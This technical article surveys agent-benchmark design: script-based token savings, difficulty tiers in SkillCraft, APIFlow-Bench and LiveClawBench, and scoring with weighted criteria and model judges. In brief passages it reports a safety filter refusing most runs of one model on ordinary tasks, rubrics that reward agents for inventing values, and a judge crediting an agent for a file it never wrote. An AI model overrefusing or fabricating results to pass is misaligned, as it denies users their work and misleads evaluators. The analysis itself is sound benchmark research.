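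One-off scripts cut GPT-5.2's token use by 95%, but its success rate fell from 94% to 85%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop in success to the loss of the agent loop. An agent that reads each reply can react to a missing value, while a script written in advance may crash or store the wrong data. Only 68% of the one-off scripts ran successfully, compared with at least 97% of the saved scripts.

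Skill Mode also solved fewer tasks than the base mode on this subset, although it solved more on the full set. Chen and colleagues don't explain the reversal or how they chose the 48 tasks. The differences are only two to four tasks per model, so the token savings are much better established than any effect on success.

All of these token figures cover only tasks solved in both modes, so runs where the agent gave up early do not lower a mode's average. But this also excludes DeepSeek-V3.2's failed cocktail run, which used more than twice the model's Skill Mode average of 0.53 million tokens. Failed base runs are excluded too, so the overall direction of the bias is unclear.

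The selection also makes it hard to compare models. GPT-5.2's averages cover between 97 and 109 of the 126 tasks, while Kimi-K2-Thinking's cover at most 55, because it solved only that many in the base mode. Each model's average is therefore taken over a different set of tasks, and a weak model's set probably contains more easy ones.

The paired average shows how many tokens a script saves on tasks that both methods solve, so it leaves out failed attempts. Builders can also report the tokens used in all runs, including failures, divided by the number of tasks solved. For example, an agent that attempts 100 tasks at 0.3 million tokens each and solves 80 uses 0.375 million tokens per solved task.

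## How are difficulty tiers built, and do they measure difficulty?

A builder can label a task easy, medium or hard by its size, before any agent has attempted it, or by how often agents solve it. SkillCraft uses size. Labeling by size takes almost no effort, and a builder can always make a task larger, but a larger task is not necessarily harder.

### SkillCraft's two axes

In SkillCraft, Chen and colleagues scale each seed task by the number of entities, N, and the number of calls per entity, M. Increasing N might turn a task about the commits of one repository into a task about five repositories. The number of data calls is N times M. TaskCraft, a system that generates agent tasks automatically, similarly extends simple tasks in width and depth.

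| Tier | Variants per family | Entities (N) | Calls per entity (M) | Data calls | Tasks in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 63 |
| Medium | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 42 |
| Hard | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 21 |

Half of the 126 tasks are easy, so a model's overall success rate mostly reflects short tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 87% of all tasks in the base mode, but its success rate would be 84% if the three tiers counted equally.

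The number of entities and the number of calls per entity always rise together, so it is impossible to tell which one lowers success. A builder could compare them directly by including one task with three entities and five calls each and another with five entities and three calls each, since both take 15 calls.

The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the three tiers: 3, 5 and 7 subtasks in the caption to its list of API sources, but 3, 4 and 5 in the main text. The measured tool calls support the main text. At those sizes, the tasks should take 11, 18 and 27 calls, including the two closing calls, and MiniMax-M2.1 averaged 12.1, 18.6 and 26.8 in the base mode. A task with seven entities and five calls each would need 37. Individual families may still differ from the main text's sizes, so anyone reusing a family should count the entities in its released prompts.

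### A cocktail menu in three sizes

The table below is an invented example of how a builder could scale a family like SkillCraft's cocktail menus.

| Tier | Cocktails | Calls for each cocktail |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Margarita, Mojito, Daiquiri | Recipe; drinks with the same main ingredient; drinks in the same category |
| Medium | The same three and Negroni | The same three and drinks served in the same glass |
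| Hard | The same four and Manhattan | The same four and a description of the main ingredient |

In every tier, the agent has to fetch the Margarita's recipe first, because the other calls need the ingredient, category and glass it contains. The hard task has four of these calls instead of two, but none of them depends on another, so the longest chain still has two steps.

Chen and colleagues describe the second axis as linking subtasks into longer chains. Their example of fetching commits, identifying the contributors and then correlating the two is a real chain. But their hard GitLab task consists mostly of collecting five separate kinds of information about each project, which an agent could request in any order. Raising M therefore doesn't guarantee a longer chain.

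One lookup can serve two similar cocktails, so a builder who wants a task to take exactly 25 calls has to choose cocktails that differ in every property the task looks up.

### What size alone predicts

In the simplest model of how task length affects success, a task takes n calls and an agent gets each one right independently with probability p. If any mistake fails the task, the chance of success is p to the power n. At 99% reliability per call, an agent would solve 91% of tasks with 9 calls, 85% with 16 and 78% with 25.

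A model's easy-tier result gives an estimate of its p, which predicts its hard-tier result. The table shows six of the eight models in the base mode.

| Model | Easy (9 calls) | Medium (16 calls) | Hard (25 calls) | Hard, predicted from easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 93% | 95% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 81% | 76% | 83% |
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 64% | 57% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 67% | 52% | 53% |
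| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 67% | 60% | 43% | 32% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 40% | 38% | 13% |

The predictions are good for GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-R1, and off by only one to three of the 21 hard tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Kimi-K2-Thinking was predicted to solve about three hard tasks but solved eight, probably because its failures depend more on the task family than on task length. A model may pass all six variants in a family if it understands the output format, but will fail all six if it doesn't.

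The model also assumes that a single mistake fails the task, but a SkillCraft task passes with 90% of the points. A typical grader gives half of the points for correct fields. Suppose a wrong call loses only its share of that half. In an easy task with nine calls, each call is worth 5.6 points, so the agent can get one wrong and still pass. In a hard task with 25 calls, each is worth 2 points, so it can get at least four wrong. An agent with 95% reliability per call would then pass 93% of easy tasks and more than 99% of hard ones, which reverses the intended order.

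Most models still did worse on the hard tier, so the additional failures probably come from problems that affect a whole file or run, such as losing track of earlier results, rather than from isolated wrong calls. GPT-5.2's runs fit this explanation. It made many extra tool calls on hard tasks but few on easy ones, where it averaged 12.5 calls and the design requires 11.

### Length without difficulty

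Repeating a subtask for another entity adds work but often requires no new decision. An agent that has worked out how to process the Margarita can do the same for the Mojito, and a mistake with one drink doesn't affect the other. Three results from SkillCraft suggest that much of the hard tier is this kind of repetition.

Some models needed barely more turns for hard tasks than for easy ones. MiniMax-M2.1 averaged 7.7 turns on easy tasks and 8.2 on hard ones, although its tool calls more than doubled. It must have made several calls in a single turn, which is only possible when the calls don't depend on each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer calls per turn, and its average rose from 19 turns on easy tasks to 26 on hard ones.

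Scripts also transferred between tiers. Chen and colleagues let agents save scripts while solving easy variants and then use them on the hard variant of the same family. At least 99% of the script runs succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 19 of 21 tasks, up from 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all 21, up from 20. However, the easy scripts reduced Claude's token use on hard tasks by only 19%, compared with 76% for scripts saved on the hard tasks themselves. An easy script presumably makes only three of the five calls for each entity, so the larger M does add new work.

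In Skill Mode, where agents could save scripts during the task, the tiers no longer ranked the tasks reliably. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 75% of the easy tasks, 60% of the medium ones and 71% of the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 95%, 98% and 95%. GPT-5.2 still did worse at each harder tier, solving 95%, 88% and 81%.

All eight models date from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 20 of the 21 hard tasks without scripts, so the hard tier probably won't separate the strongest agents of late 2026 very well. Adding a sixth or seventh cocktail would make each run more expensive but might not make the tasks harder.

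### Dependent chains

A builder can make mistakes matter more by leaving the later entities out of the prompt, so that the agent has to find each one from the one before. The cocktail task could name only the Margarita and ask the agent to find its main ingredient, take the alphabetically next drink that contains it, look up that drink's glass, take the first other drink served in that glass, and continue from there. One wrong choice would change every later drink, but so could a single new entry in the database, so the builder would have to grade against stored API replies.

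APIFlow-Bench, which researchers at the API company Postman published with results from June and July 2026, generates such chains automatically on simulated services. It has 226 of them, along with 241 single subtasks. Wan and colleagues start by having a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, help to build a simulated service with its own endpoints and data. A generator then adds subtasks one at a time:

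1. The generator proposes a subtask. In one example, an agent must replace an expired access token and then read the current value from a weather station.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 attempts the subtask ten times, in the same environment that the evaluated models will use. At least three attempts have to succeed.
3. If too few succeed, the generator repairs the subtask up to three times and then replaces it once. If the replacement also fails, the chain ends at the last subtask that worked.
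4. After a success, the generator saves the agent's stored values and the changes on the server. The next subtask starts from that state.

Some subtasks also depend on much earlier ones. For example, an early subtask may create a record, and a later one may need the identifier the server assigned to it. The generator keeps a list of these open dependencies so that later subtasks can use them.

The researchers turned each finished chain into several tasks. For different values of k, they combined the first k subtasks into one task with a single overall instruction, and they also included the subtasks separately, so they could compare short and long tasks within the same simulated service. They produced 13 chains, 11 of which reached the full 20 subtasks. Before publishing a chain, they replayed its reference solution to confirm that the grader accepted it. They did not require a model to solve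 the whole chain from start to finish, so the evidence that a long chain is solvable comes from the replay and the later evaluation.

On single subtasks, 18 of the 19 models passed between 88% and 97% of runs, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 77%. Pass rates fell as the chains grew, to between 44% and 73% with 20 subtasks. The models' pass rates were much further apart on the long chains, but the estimates come from 11 chains and are so uncertain that the uncertainty ranges of all 19 models overlap.

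### Why long chains are easier than independence predicts

If a model passes 93% of single subtasks and the subtasks are independent, it should pass only 23% of 20-subtask chains. Even the weakest model passed almost twice that share. There are at least three reasons for the gap, and none requires agents to become more reliable in long tasks.

When Wan and colleagues chain subtasks, an agent's pass depends only on the final answer, the state that the last subtask should leave behind, and the states from earlier subtasks on which later ones depend. The grader records the other checks for diagnosis only. An agent can therefore get the seventh subtask wrong and still pass if nothing later needs its result. If an agent passes each check 93% of the time, pass rates of 73% and 44% correspond to about four and eleven checks in a row, not twenty.

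Agents also seem to do much less than twenty subtasks' worth of work. The median run on the longest chains had 13 tool calls, less than one per subtask. Postman's *APIFlow-Bench 1.0 Leaderboard* lists averages of 10 to 19 calls, depending on the model, for single subtasks labeled hard. The long task gives one compressed goal, which agents can probably reach without repeating every step the generator took. The number 20 therefore describes how the builder produced the task better than how long the agent has to work.

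Finally, failures cluster in certain chains. A model with 99% reliability per subtask in half of the chains and 87% in the other half would still average 93%, but it would pass 82% of the first group and 6% of the second, or 44% overall. The real results are similarly uneven. Across all models, only 6% of runs passed the three chains that mainly tested authentication, which require the agent to renew its access repeatedly. All 19 models handled the one chain about confirming that changes had taken effect, and all but two small models handled the one about following pages of results.

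Wan and colleagues conclude that the kind of skill in a long chain mattered far more than the choice of model. They used only one to three chains per skill, so the finding applies only to those chains. It is still a useful warning that a builder cannot work out a chain's difficulty from the difficulty of its parts. Ten models passed at least 93% of the hard-labelled authentication subtasks. They could easily renew access once but had trouble doing it throughout a long task.

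### Why adding obstacles did not help

Wan and colleagues first tried to make tasks harder by adding obstacles, such as more authentication steps, tighter rate limits and more misleading endpoints, before turning to longer chains. If the documentation or an error message explained an obstacle, the strong model that tested each task worked out the solution and kept passing. If nothing explained it, the model correctly reported that it was blocked, and the pass rate fell to zero.

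They infer that almost no fair task is still hard for the best models, and that a low pass rate does not show whether a task is hard or broken. The second claim is right, so builders who base tiers on pass rates need separate proof that each task has a solution.

The first claim is too broad. The obstacles in this experiment were mechanical, so the results are better evidence that such obstacles no longer make tasks hard for capable models. A capable model can deal with a rate limit, for example, once it has read the error message. Tasks with vague requests or contradictory data have stayed hard for strong models even after people checked that they were solvable, as the benchmarks below show.

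Wan and colleagues also propose a more useful purpose for hard tasks: distinguishing stronger models from weaker ones. A task that the best model passes nine times in ten and a weaker model passes one time in ten is more informative than a task that no model solves. By that standard, a builder should look at the spread of results in each tier as well as the average.

### Labels from the builder and labels from results

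APIFlow-Bench labels every task by difficulty when its generator creates the task, but these labels predicted little. Across 19 models and 82 single subtasks labeled hard, 93.1% of runs passed. Postman also publishes results for 69 tasks labeled easy, from a larger group of 24 models.

| Model | Tasks created as easy | Single subtasks created as hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.4% | 97.6% |
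| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 81.4% | 74.4% |

The difficulty label made a visible difference only for the small models. The two sets are not perfectly comparable, because the easy set is not limited to single subtasks, but the strongest models should not have scored slightly higher on the hard set. Two newer models, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 97.1% and 94.2% on the easy set, within the same narrow range.

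Postman has since added a second label based on each task's content and transcripts of successful runs. Among the tasks created as easy, GPT-5.5 passed 99% of runs on those newly labeled easy and 77% on those newly labeled hard, so the transcripts evidently showed some difficulty that the generator's plan missed. Among the tasks created as hard, however, GPT-5.5's results differed by only four points between the new labels.

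The alternative is to run a model first and assign tiers by its score. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for 134 tasks in which a personal assistant works across simulated applications such as email and calendars. The anchor, the model whose results define the tiers, was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, run three times on each task. Tasks with an average score above 0.7 were rated easy, those above 0.3 medium and the rest hard, which gave 69 easy, 46 medium and 19 hard tasks. The table shows the average scores, out of 100, of the anchor and four of the other 16 models.

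| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 95.6 | 67.3 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4 | 67.7 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1 | 56.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (anchor) | 84.6 | 58.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47.1 | 20.0 | 3.4 |

All 17 models scored highest on the easy tier and lowest on the hard one, and the drops were far larger than SkillCraft's. Tasks that were hard for one model were generally hard for models from other companies too. The anchor model's results are less informative because the tiers were based on its scores.

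Most of the 19 hard tasks are probably not broken, although the evidence doesn't prove that every one is sound. Three annotators reviewed each task, checked whether it was solvable and ran it from start to finish. GLM-5.1 also solved four of the 19 at least once in three attempts, so they can't all be defective. Wan and colleagues considered tasks of this kind almost nonexistent.

With only three anchor runs per task, bad luck can put a task in the hard tier. The tiers also become outdated, because a stronger anchor would move many tasks into the easy tier. And a model may score low for reasons unrelated to the task. Claude Fable 5 passed only 16% of the tasks that APIFlow-Bench designed to be easy, because a safety filter declined 85% of its runs. With that model as the anchor, most of those tasks would have counted as hard. Builders can reduce this problem by using several models from different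 companies as anchors and excluding runs that a filter stopped.

Measured tiers also don't explain why a task is hard. Long and colleagues therefore record up to six complicating factors for each task. Scores were 11.6 points lower when a task required several services to work together, 17.4 points lower when the user left part of the goal unstated, and 20.6 points lower when the agent had to recheck its result after the environment had changed, though the last figure comes from few tasks. Scores also fell as factors were combined, with the best models averaging 0.83 on tasks with no factor and 0.62 on tasks with two.

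These comparisons are between different tasks, so an effect attributed to a factor may come from something else its tasks have in common. For the strongest models, the factors explained 18.6% of the variation between tasks and the subject area explained 9.6%, leaving more than two thirds unexplained.

### Difficulty in the request and the data

A cleaner test keeps the correct solution fixed and changes only what surrounds it. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes structural difficulty, which comes from the sequence of tool calls, from interaction difficulty, which comes from the user's request and the data the agent finds. Its method extends τ²-Bench, a customer service benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated user with tasks such as changing a flight.

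The method starts with a sequence of tools, and a language model writes a task that requires it, with a clear request and a step-by-step description. Another model then makes the request vaguer and the user less cooperative, and adds misleading records to the database, such as a flight on the right route with no free seats. The correct sequence of calls stays the same. In the airline and retail domains, two agents succeeded 36% to 55% less often on the altered tasks when Gemini 3 Pro made the changes, and 16% to 37% less often when GPT-5.2 made them.

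Keren and colleagues found gaps of 13 to 20 percentage points between tasks with short and long sequences, and of 16 to 31 points between tasks that mostly read data and tasks with many calls that change it. A benchmark on read-only services has no calls that change data, so its difficulty has to come from sequence length and the request itself.

The full set of new tasks lowered the scores of nearly every agent. With GPT-5.2 as the simulated user, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 82% to 56% on airline tasks, from 87% to 55% on retail tasks and from 94% to 61% on telecom tasks. Part of this drop is due to length, because the average airline task grew from about three calls to eleven. Fifteen tasks went unsolved, and the researchers judged all of them valid after examining them by hand, which is further evidence that fair tasks can be hard.

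Public services already contain misleading records. A search for "Guinea" can also match Guinea-Bissau, Equatorial Guinea and Papua New Guinea, and a search for "Margarita" can return several variations of the drink. A task that describes its entities instead of naming them, for example as the West African country whose capital is Conakry, uses this difficulty without adding any calls.

Starting data can also contain contradictions. In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) build assistant tasks with conflicting sources, outdated drafts, several names for the same person, and steps that depend on information elsewhere. In a small test, they moved key requirements for four tasks into the memory of an agent running on Qwen3.5-Plus, then added unhelpful entries. Irrelevant entries lowered its average score by 23 points, entries that contradicted the correct ones by 30, and plausible but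 wrong ones by 34. Much of the drop came from one task, whose score fell from 77 to 23 in all three conditions. Without it, contradictory entries lowered the average by 22 points.

Some of the difficulty in these tasks comes from formatting. Liang and colleagues also count strict field names, sorting orders and date formats as sources of difficulty, and 75% of the failed runs in their main evaluation contained a formatting error. Strict formats reliably lower scores, but a benchmark that relies on them partly measures how carefully a model follows a template rather than how well it reasons.

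A builder who uses public APIs usually cannot edit the data, but two services often disagree. For example, one may report a country's population for an earlier year than the other. A task could require the agent to get the population from both services and use the more recent figure. The prompt has to state that rule, or an agent that makes a reasonable choice may fail, and the task will look hard when it is only unclear.

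## How is an agent's output scored with weighted criteria?

SkillCraft's grading program runs several checks on the agent's JSON file, each worth a fixed number of points, and adds up the points earned. A file that is mostly right therefore gets most of the points. This suits long tasks, where one mistake in 25 calls would otherwise leave the agent with no credit for its correct work.

### The formula and SkillCraft's weights

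Each check is a weighted criterion. It has a weight *w* and returns a score *c* between 0 and 1. The file's score out of 100 is

score = 100 × (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Some criteria, such as whether the file exists, return only 0 or 1. Others return a fraction, such as 0.8 if 20 of 25 values are correct.

Chen and colleagues wrote the grading rules for each task by hand. They list four typical criteria with their weights but do not define the criteria further, so the right-hand column gives the most natural reading of each.

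| Criterion | Weight | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Output file exists | 10 | The agent saved a file under the required name |
| Valid JSON | 10 | A parser can read the file |
| Data completeness | 30 | The required entities and fields are present |
| Field-level accuracy | 50 | The values match the reference answer |

If a missing comma stops the grader from parsing the file, the grader can't find any fields in it, so the file loses the points for those fields as well as the 10 for valid JSON. It keeps only the 10 points for existing. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) uses a stricter validity check, which a reply passes only if it parses and matches a schema, a formal description of the required fields and their types.

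A completeness criterion must define when an empty value counts as missing. In a task that uses the Genderize API, `null` can be the correct answer for one name and a sign that the agent skipped the call for another. A grader that treats every `null` as missing would penalize an agent for correctly copying the API's response.

### Comparing one value

The grader measures accuracy by comparing each value with a reference answer, which is hard to obtain when the data keep changing. The choice of comparison rule, called a comparator, can determine whether a reasonable answer counts as correct.

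Exact match is the strictest comparator. *Benchy* (2026), a proposed common format for benchmarks, defines it for text as identical characters, including spaces and capitalization, so "Old Fashioned" and "Old fashioned" would not match. A difference in data type can also cause a mismatch. SkillCraft's cocktail search returns the Margarita's identifier as the text `"11007"`, and an agent could easily write the number `11007`. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026), a study of misplaced records in JSON written by models, never counts text and a number as a match, even if the digits are the same. The graders in *scBench* (2026), a benchmark on genetic data, convert text to a number before a numeric comparison. Either rule is defensible, but the strict one is fair only if the prompt states the type.

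Comparing normalized text accepts more variation. For example, the scBench graders trim spaces and ignore capitalization in multiple-choice answers. Fuzzy matching also accepts a value whose spelling is close enough to the reference, which is risky for names. "Gambia" and "Zambia" differ in one letter of six, so a threshold of 80% similarity would accept the wrong country.

Numeric answers usually need a tolerance. An absolute tolerance accepts values within a fixed distance of the reference, and a relative tolerance accepts values within a fixed percentage. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests data analysis in biology, sets tolerances by how much reasonable methods differ. One example allows an error of 50 in a count of 1,374,915 cells. In tasks on public APIs, reasonable methods differ less, mainly in rounding. If an agent may round temperatures to one decimal place, a tolerance of 0.05 degrees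 is enough.

A relative tolerance doesn't work near zero because the formula divides by the reference value, so it cannot be used to grade a count of zero open issues or a temperature of 0°C. A tolerance can also be too wide to catch likely mistakes. Many countries' populations change by less than 1% a year, so a 1% tolerance would accept an answer that used the previous year's figure.

No single comparison method suits every field in a file, so *ExtractBench* (2026) sets the method separately for each field in the schema. *SO-Bench* (2025) uses a model to label each field as exact, fuzzy or ignored. The cocktail prompt printed in SkillCraft includes an estimated preparation time but no rule for estimating it, so that field is a good candidate for the "ignored" label.

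Some derived fields have a similar problem. The hard GitLab prompt asks for an activity score from 0 to 100, with 40% based on commits, but the printed version gives no rule for converting commits into points. It also labels a project "healthy" from 70 and "moderate" from 40 to 70, so a score of exactly 70 fits both. Two agents with identical data could reasonably write different values, and no comparator can fix that. The builder has to complete the rule in the prompt or grade only the data behind the score.

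### Matching records and lists

A grader has to match each value in the output to one in the reference before comparing them. A simple grader matches by position, comparing the first cocktail in the file with the first in the reference, and so on. The main accuracy measure in The Structured Output Benchmark works this way, so correct values in the wrong order score zero. This is too strict for a cocktail menu unless the prompt specifies an order. A better grader matches cocktails by name.

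The opposite mistake is to check only that each correct value appears somewhere in the file. An agent that swaps the details of the Mojito and the Negroni would then receive full marks. *Right Values, Wrong Places* exposes this error by reporting both the share of correct values that appear anywhere and the share that appear in the right place. A large gap between the two means the model copied the data but mixed up the records.

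Some tasks ask for an unordered set, such as all drinks with the same ingredient or all cats from the same country. The grader can compute recall, the share of the correct items that the agent listed, and precision, the share of the agent's items that are correct. If the grader used only recall, an agent could score well by listing too many items. For example, if ten drinks contain the ingredient and the agent lists 100 drinks that include all ten, its recall is 100% but its precision is 10%. F1, the usual way to combine the two, would be 18%. *MarrBench* (2026), a computer vision benchmark, multiplies some scores by a factor that falls when the agent uses a one-sided strategy like this.

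### Scoring a five-by-five task

Suppose a hard cocktail task has 25 equally weighted values, five for each of five drinks, and the grader awards completeness points in proportion to the values filled in and accuracy points in proportion to the values that are correct. Each blank value loses 1.2 points for completeness and 2 for accuracy, while each wrong value loses only the 2 for accuracy. Every file in the table receives 20 points for existing and being valid JSON.

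| File | Completeness (of 30) | Accuracy (of 50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong value | 30 | 48 | 98 |
| Four wrong values | 30 | 42 | 92 |
| Five wrong values | 30 | 40 | 90 |
| Four blank values | 25.2 | 42 | 87.2 |
| One cocktail missing | 24 | 40 | 84 |

The main text of the SkillCraft paper counts a task as solved at 90% or more, but its appendix requires more than 90%. The file with five wrong values scores exactly 90, so it passes under the first rule and fails under the second. In the medium tier, two blank values out of 16 also give exactly 90. If a grader uses fractions, adding 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 in that order in ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives slightly less than 0.9, which fails under both rules. Scoring in whole points avoids this error.

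A threshold of at least 90 also allows more errors in larger tasks. A run can pass with one wrong value in an easy task (two would lower the score to 88.9), three in a medium task and five in a hard one. Some benchmarks avoid this by counting a run as a success only if it earns the full score. According to *AgentTime* (2026), OSWorld 2.0 and Agents' Last Exam both do this while still giving partial credit.

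The rubric also rewards guessing, at least under the proportional reading. An agent that cannot find four values and leaves them blank fails with 87.2, while one that invents four wrong values passes with 92. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on software specifications, removes this incentive by giving +1 for a criterion that the output satisfies, 0 for one it misses and −1 for one it contradicts. If the cocktail grader scored only its 25 values and used this rule, an agent would get 84% with four blanks and 68% with four wrong values. But an honest agent would also lose twice as many points when a reference answer is outdated.

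A milder option is to give an agent that admits it doesn't know the same credit a random guess would earn on average. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a simulated biology benchmark, does this for questions about the direction of an effect, where "unknown" earns half a point. The same rule would suit Genderize's two labels.

### Points for no work

Under SkillCraft's typical weights, an empty but valid JSON file earns 20 points, and a file with all 25 fields filled with wrong values earns 50. These points require no correct data, so they set a floor that inflates scores. An agent that invents every value in every task averages 50 points, the same as an agent that solves half of the tasks perfectly and saves nothing in the rest.

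The floor also weakens the threshold. Half of the points require no correct value, so an agent can reach the pass mark of 90 with only 20 of 25 values (80%) correct.

A task, like a rubric, can hide a score floor when the correct answer is empty. In one of DrugTargetWorld's simulated worlds, no drug target exists, so an agent should nominate nothing, and an empty submission earns 15 points. The program scores a missing submission as an empty one, and six of the eight runs that earned these 15 points had made no submission. The same could happen in a task that asks for earthquakes above magnitude 7 in a week that had none. To guard against this, a builder can also ask for a value that requires the data, such as the largest magnitude that week.

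### Removing the floor

Rescaling subtracts what a submission without useful work earns. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses this method for data science competitions:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − score of a do-nothing submission) / (gold-medal score − score of a do-nothing submission)

A do-nothing submission then gets 0 and a gold-medal one gets 100. For SkillCraft, the top of the scale would be 100 points, and the builder has to choose either the empty file's 20 or the invented file's 50 as the bottom. With 50, an empty file would score −60, so the builder would also set negative results to zero. Before rescaling, *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) replaces each missing answer with an uninformative one, such as an empty string or a random label, so an agent that delivers nothing scores the same as one that guesses blindly.

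Rescaling every score makes averages easier to interpret, but the same runs pass if the threshold moves with the scores. Mandatory checks do change which runs pass. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 programming tasks, combines partial credit with two kinds of mandatory check. A run that fails a gate scores zero, and a run that fails a blocker cannot score above a cap, for example 60%. A cocktail grader could make valid JSON a gate and the presence of all five drinks a blocker. The file with one cocktail missing would then score 60 instead of 84.

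Once the file's existence and validity are gates, they no longer need their own points. The table compares SkillCraft's weights with two alternatives for the 25-value task.

| File | SkillCraft's weights | Rescaled from a floor of 50 | Two gates, then accuracy only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty but valid | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All values invented and wrong | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| One cocktail missing | 84 | 68 | 80 |
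| Five wrong values | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| One wrong value | 98 | 96 | 96 |

With a gate on valid JSON, an agent that adds one sentence of explanation before the JSON would lose all credit, although a person could still use its data. Builders can reserve gates for requirements that the prompt states plainly, and can have `write_file` report syntax errors.

Another method makes later criteria conditional on earlier ones. In *SaaSBench*, Ren, Zou and colleagues (2026) have agents build whole business applications and grade them with 5,370 checks. They warn that simple signals, such as whether a file exists, can give high scores to work that gets the substance wrong. Their checks form a graph, and the grader marks a check as skipped unless all the checks it depends on have passed, so that one early failure does not look like dozens of separate ones.

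In the cocktail task, the list of drinks with the same main ingredient depends on finding that ingredient. If an agent takes lime for the Margarita's main ingredient instead of tequila, the list will be wrong too, and a conditional grader would skip the list check and record only the ingredient error. The skipped check should still count toward the points available. Otherwise, a file with one cocktail missing could score 20 out of 20. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) leaves out criteria that its judge cannot decide, but separately reports how many criteria the score covers.

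Scoring submissions made without doing the task is a simple way to check whether these changes work. *BIABench* (2026), which covers the analysis of microscope images, scores an empty output folder and a submission that contains only a report describing the work, and neither earns any points. For a public API task, the test should also include a complete file with invented values.

### Choosing the weights

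SkillCraft's paper gives no reason for its 10, 10, 30 and 50 points. Other builders have asked experts or calculated the weights from results.

For *BankerToolBench* (2026), at least four experienced bankers had to agree on each task's criteria and weights. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, gives the largest weights to safety checks so that an agent cannot make up for leaking personal information by finishing routine work. Agents have few chances to do harm with read-only APIs, so the most serious error in such a task is usually using data on the wrong entity, such as Guinea-Bissau instead of Guinea.

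*InfraBench* (2026) sets each check's weight to the share of attempts that fail it, plus 0.1. If 99% of files existed, 99% were valid, 90% were complete and 60% were accurate, the weights would be about 12, 12, 22 and 54 points out of 100, close to SkillCraft's. One weakness of this method is that a broken check that no agent can pass receives the largest weight. The weights also depend on the models tested, so the researchers froze the weights after the first study.

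*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes testing a set of weights by measuring the largest share of the score that an output can keep after failing one essential criterion. If all four of SkillCraft's criteria are essential, that share is 90%, exactly the pass threshold. A file could then fail the JSON check and still pass overall if a more lenient parser recovered its values for the other checks.

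Several studies have used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, to measure how much the weights affect a ranking. In BankerToolBench, tau stayed at or above 0.944 with all weights equal or one category's weight tripled, and no model moved by more than one place. *DSAEval* (2026) compares 13 data science agents under 66 combinations of three weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in 60 of them, and MiMo-V2-Pro came first in the other six, which put the most weight on code.

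Leaving out a group of criteria can change a ranking more than changing the weights. *RubricAtlas* (2026) grades research reports on two groups of criteria, "consensus" and "differentiating". Equal weights gave a tau of 0.96 against the main ranking. With only the consensus criteria, tau fell to 0.60 and GLM replaced Claude in first place.

These studies compare average scores, but SkillCraft counts passes, so its weights also determine how many errors a passing file can contain. The table gives the largest number of wrong values a file can have and still pass with a score of at least 90, under the same proportional assumptions as before.

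| Weights (exists, valid, complete, accurate) | Easy (9 values) | Medium (16 values) | Hard (25 values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 30, 50 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With equal weights, an agent would pass a hard task with 40% of its values wrong. Builders who use a threshold can first decide how many errors they will accept, then set the weights to match.

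### When a model has to judge

A program can check nearly everything in a typical public API task, because the expected output consists of names, numbers and lists. But if a task asks for free text, such as a two-sentence summary of a recipe, no comparator can recognize every good answer, so the builder may need a language model as a judge.

*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines both approaches across 233 tasks adapted from 22 other benchmarks. A program scores 125 tasks, a model judges 73, and 35 use a hybrid of the two. The final score for a hybrid task is a weighted average of the program's score and the judge's score. The judge receives the prompt, a summary of the run, the final files and a list of human-written criteria, and scores each criterion separately.

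The judge sometimes gave points for work the agent had not done. In one run, the agent was supposed to write an answer to a file, but it only produced text that looked like a command to do so, with the correct answer inside. The judge gave full marks even though no file existed. In another run, the agent reported that it had found no anomalies in a table, and the judge credited it with the two named in the reference answer.

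Liu and colleagues used simple rules to flag suspicious positive scores among the 4,096 that involved the judge. A second model from a different company reviewed the 182 flagged cases and rejected 143, which the researchers reset to zero. In a comparison with human experts' scores on 100 runs, the review reduced the average error from 0.098 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1. The review covers only positive scores, so it cannot restore points that the judge wrongly withheld.

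Some of these errors could have been avoided without a second model. Liu and colleagues define a check that equals 1 if every required file exists and is valid and 0 otherwise, but their formula for judged tasks does not multiply the score by it. If it did, the answer without a file would have scored zero automatically. Public API benchmarks can easily multiply scores by this check, because each task already names its output file.

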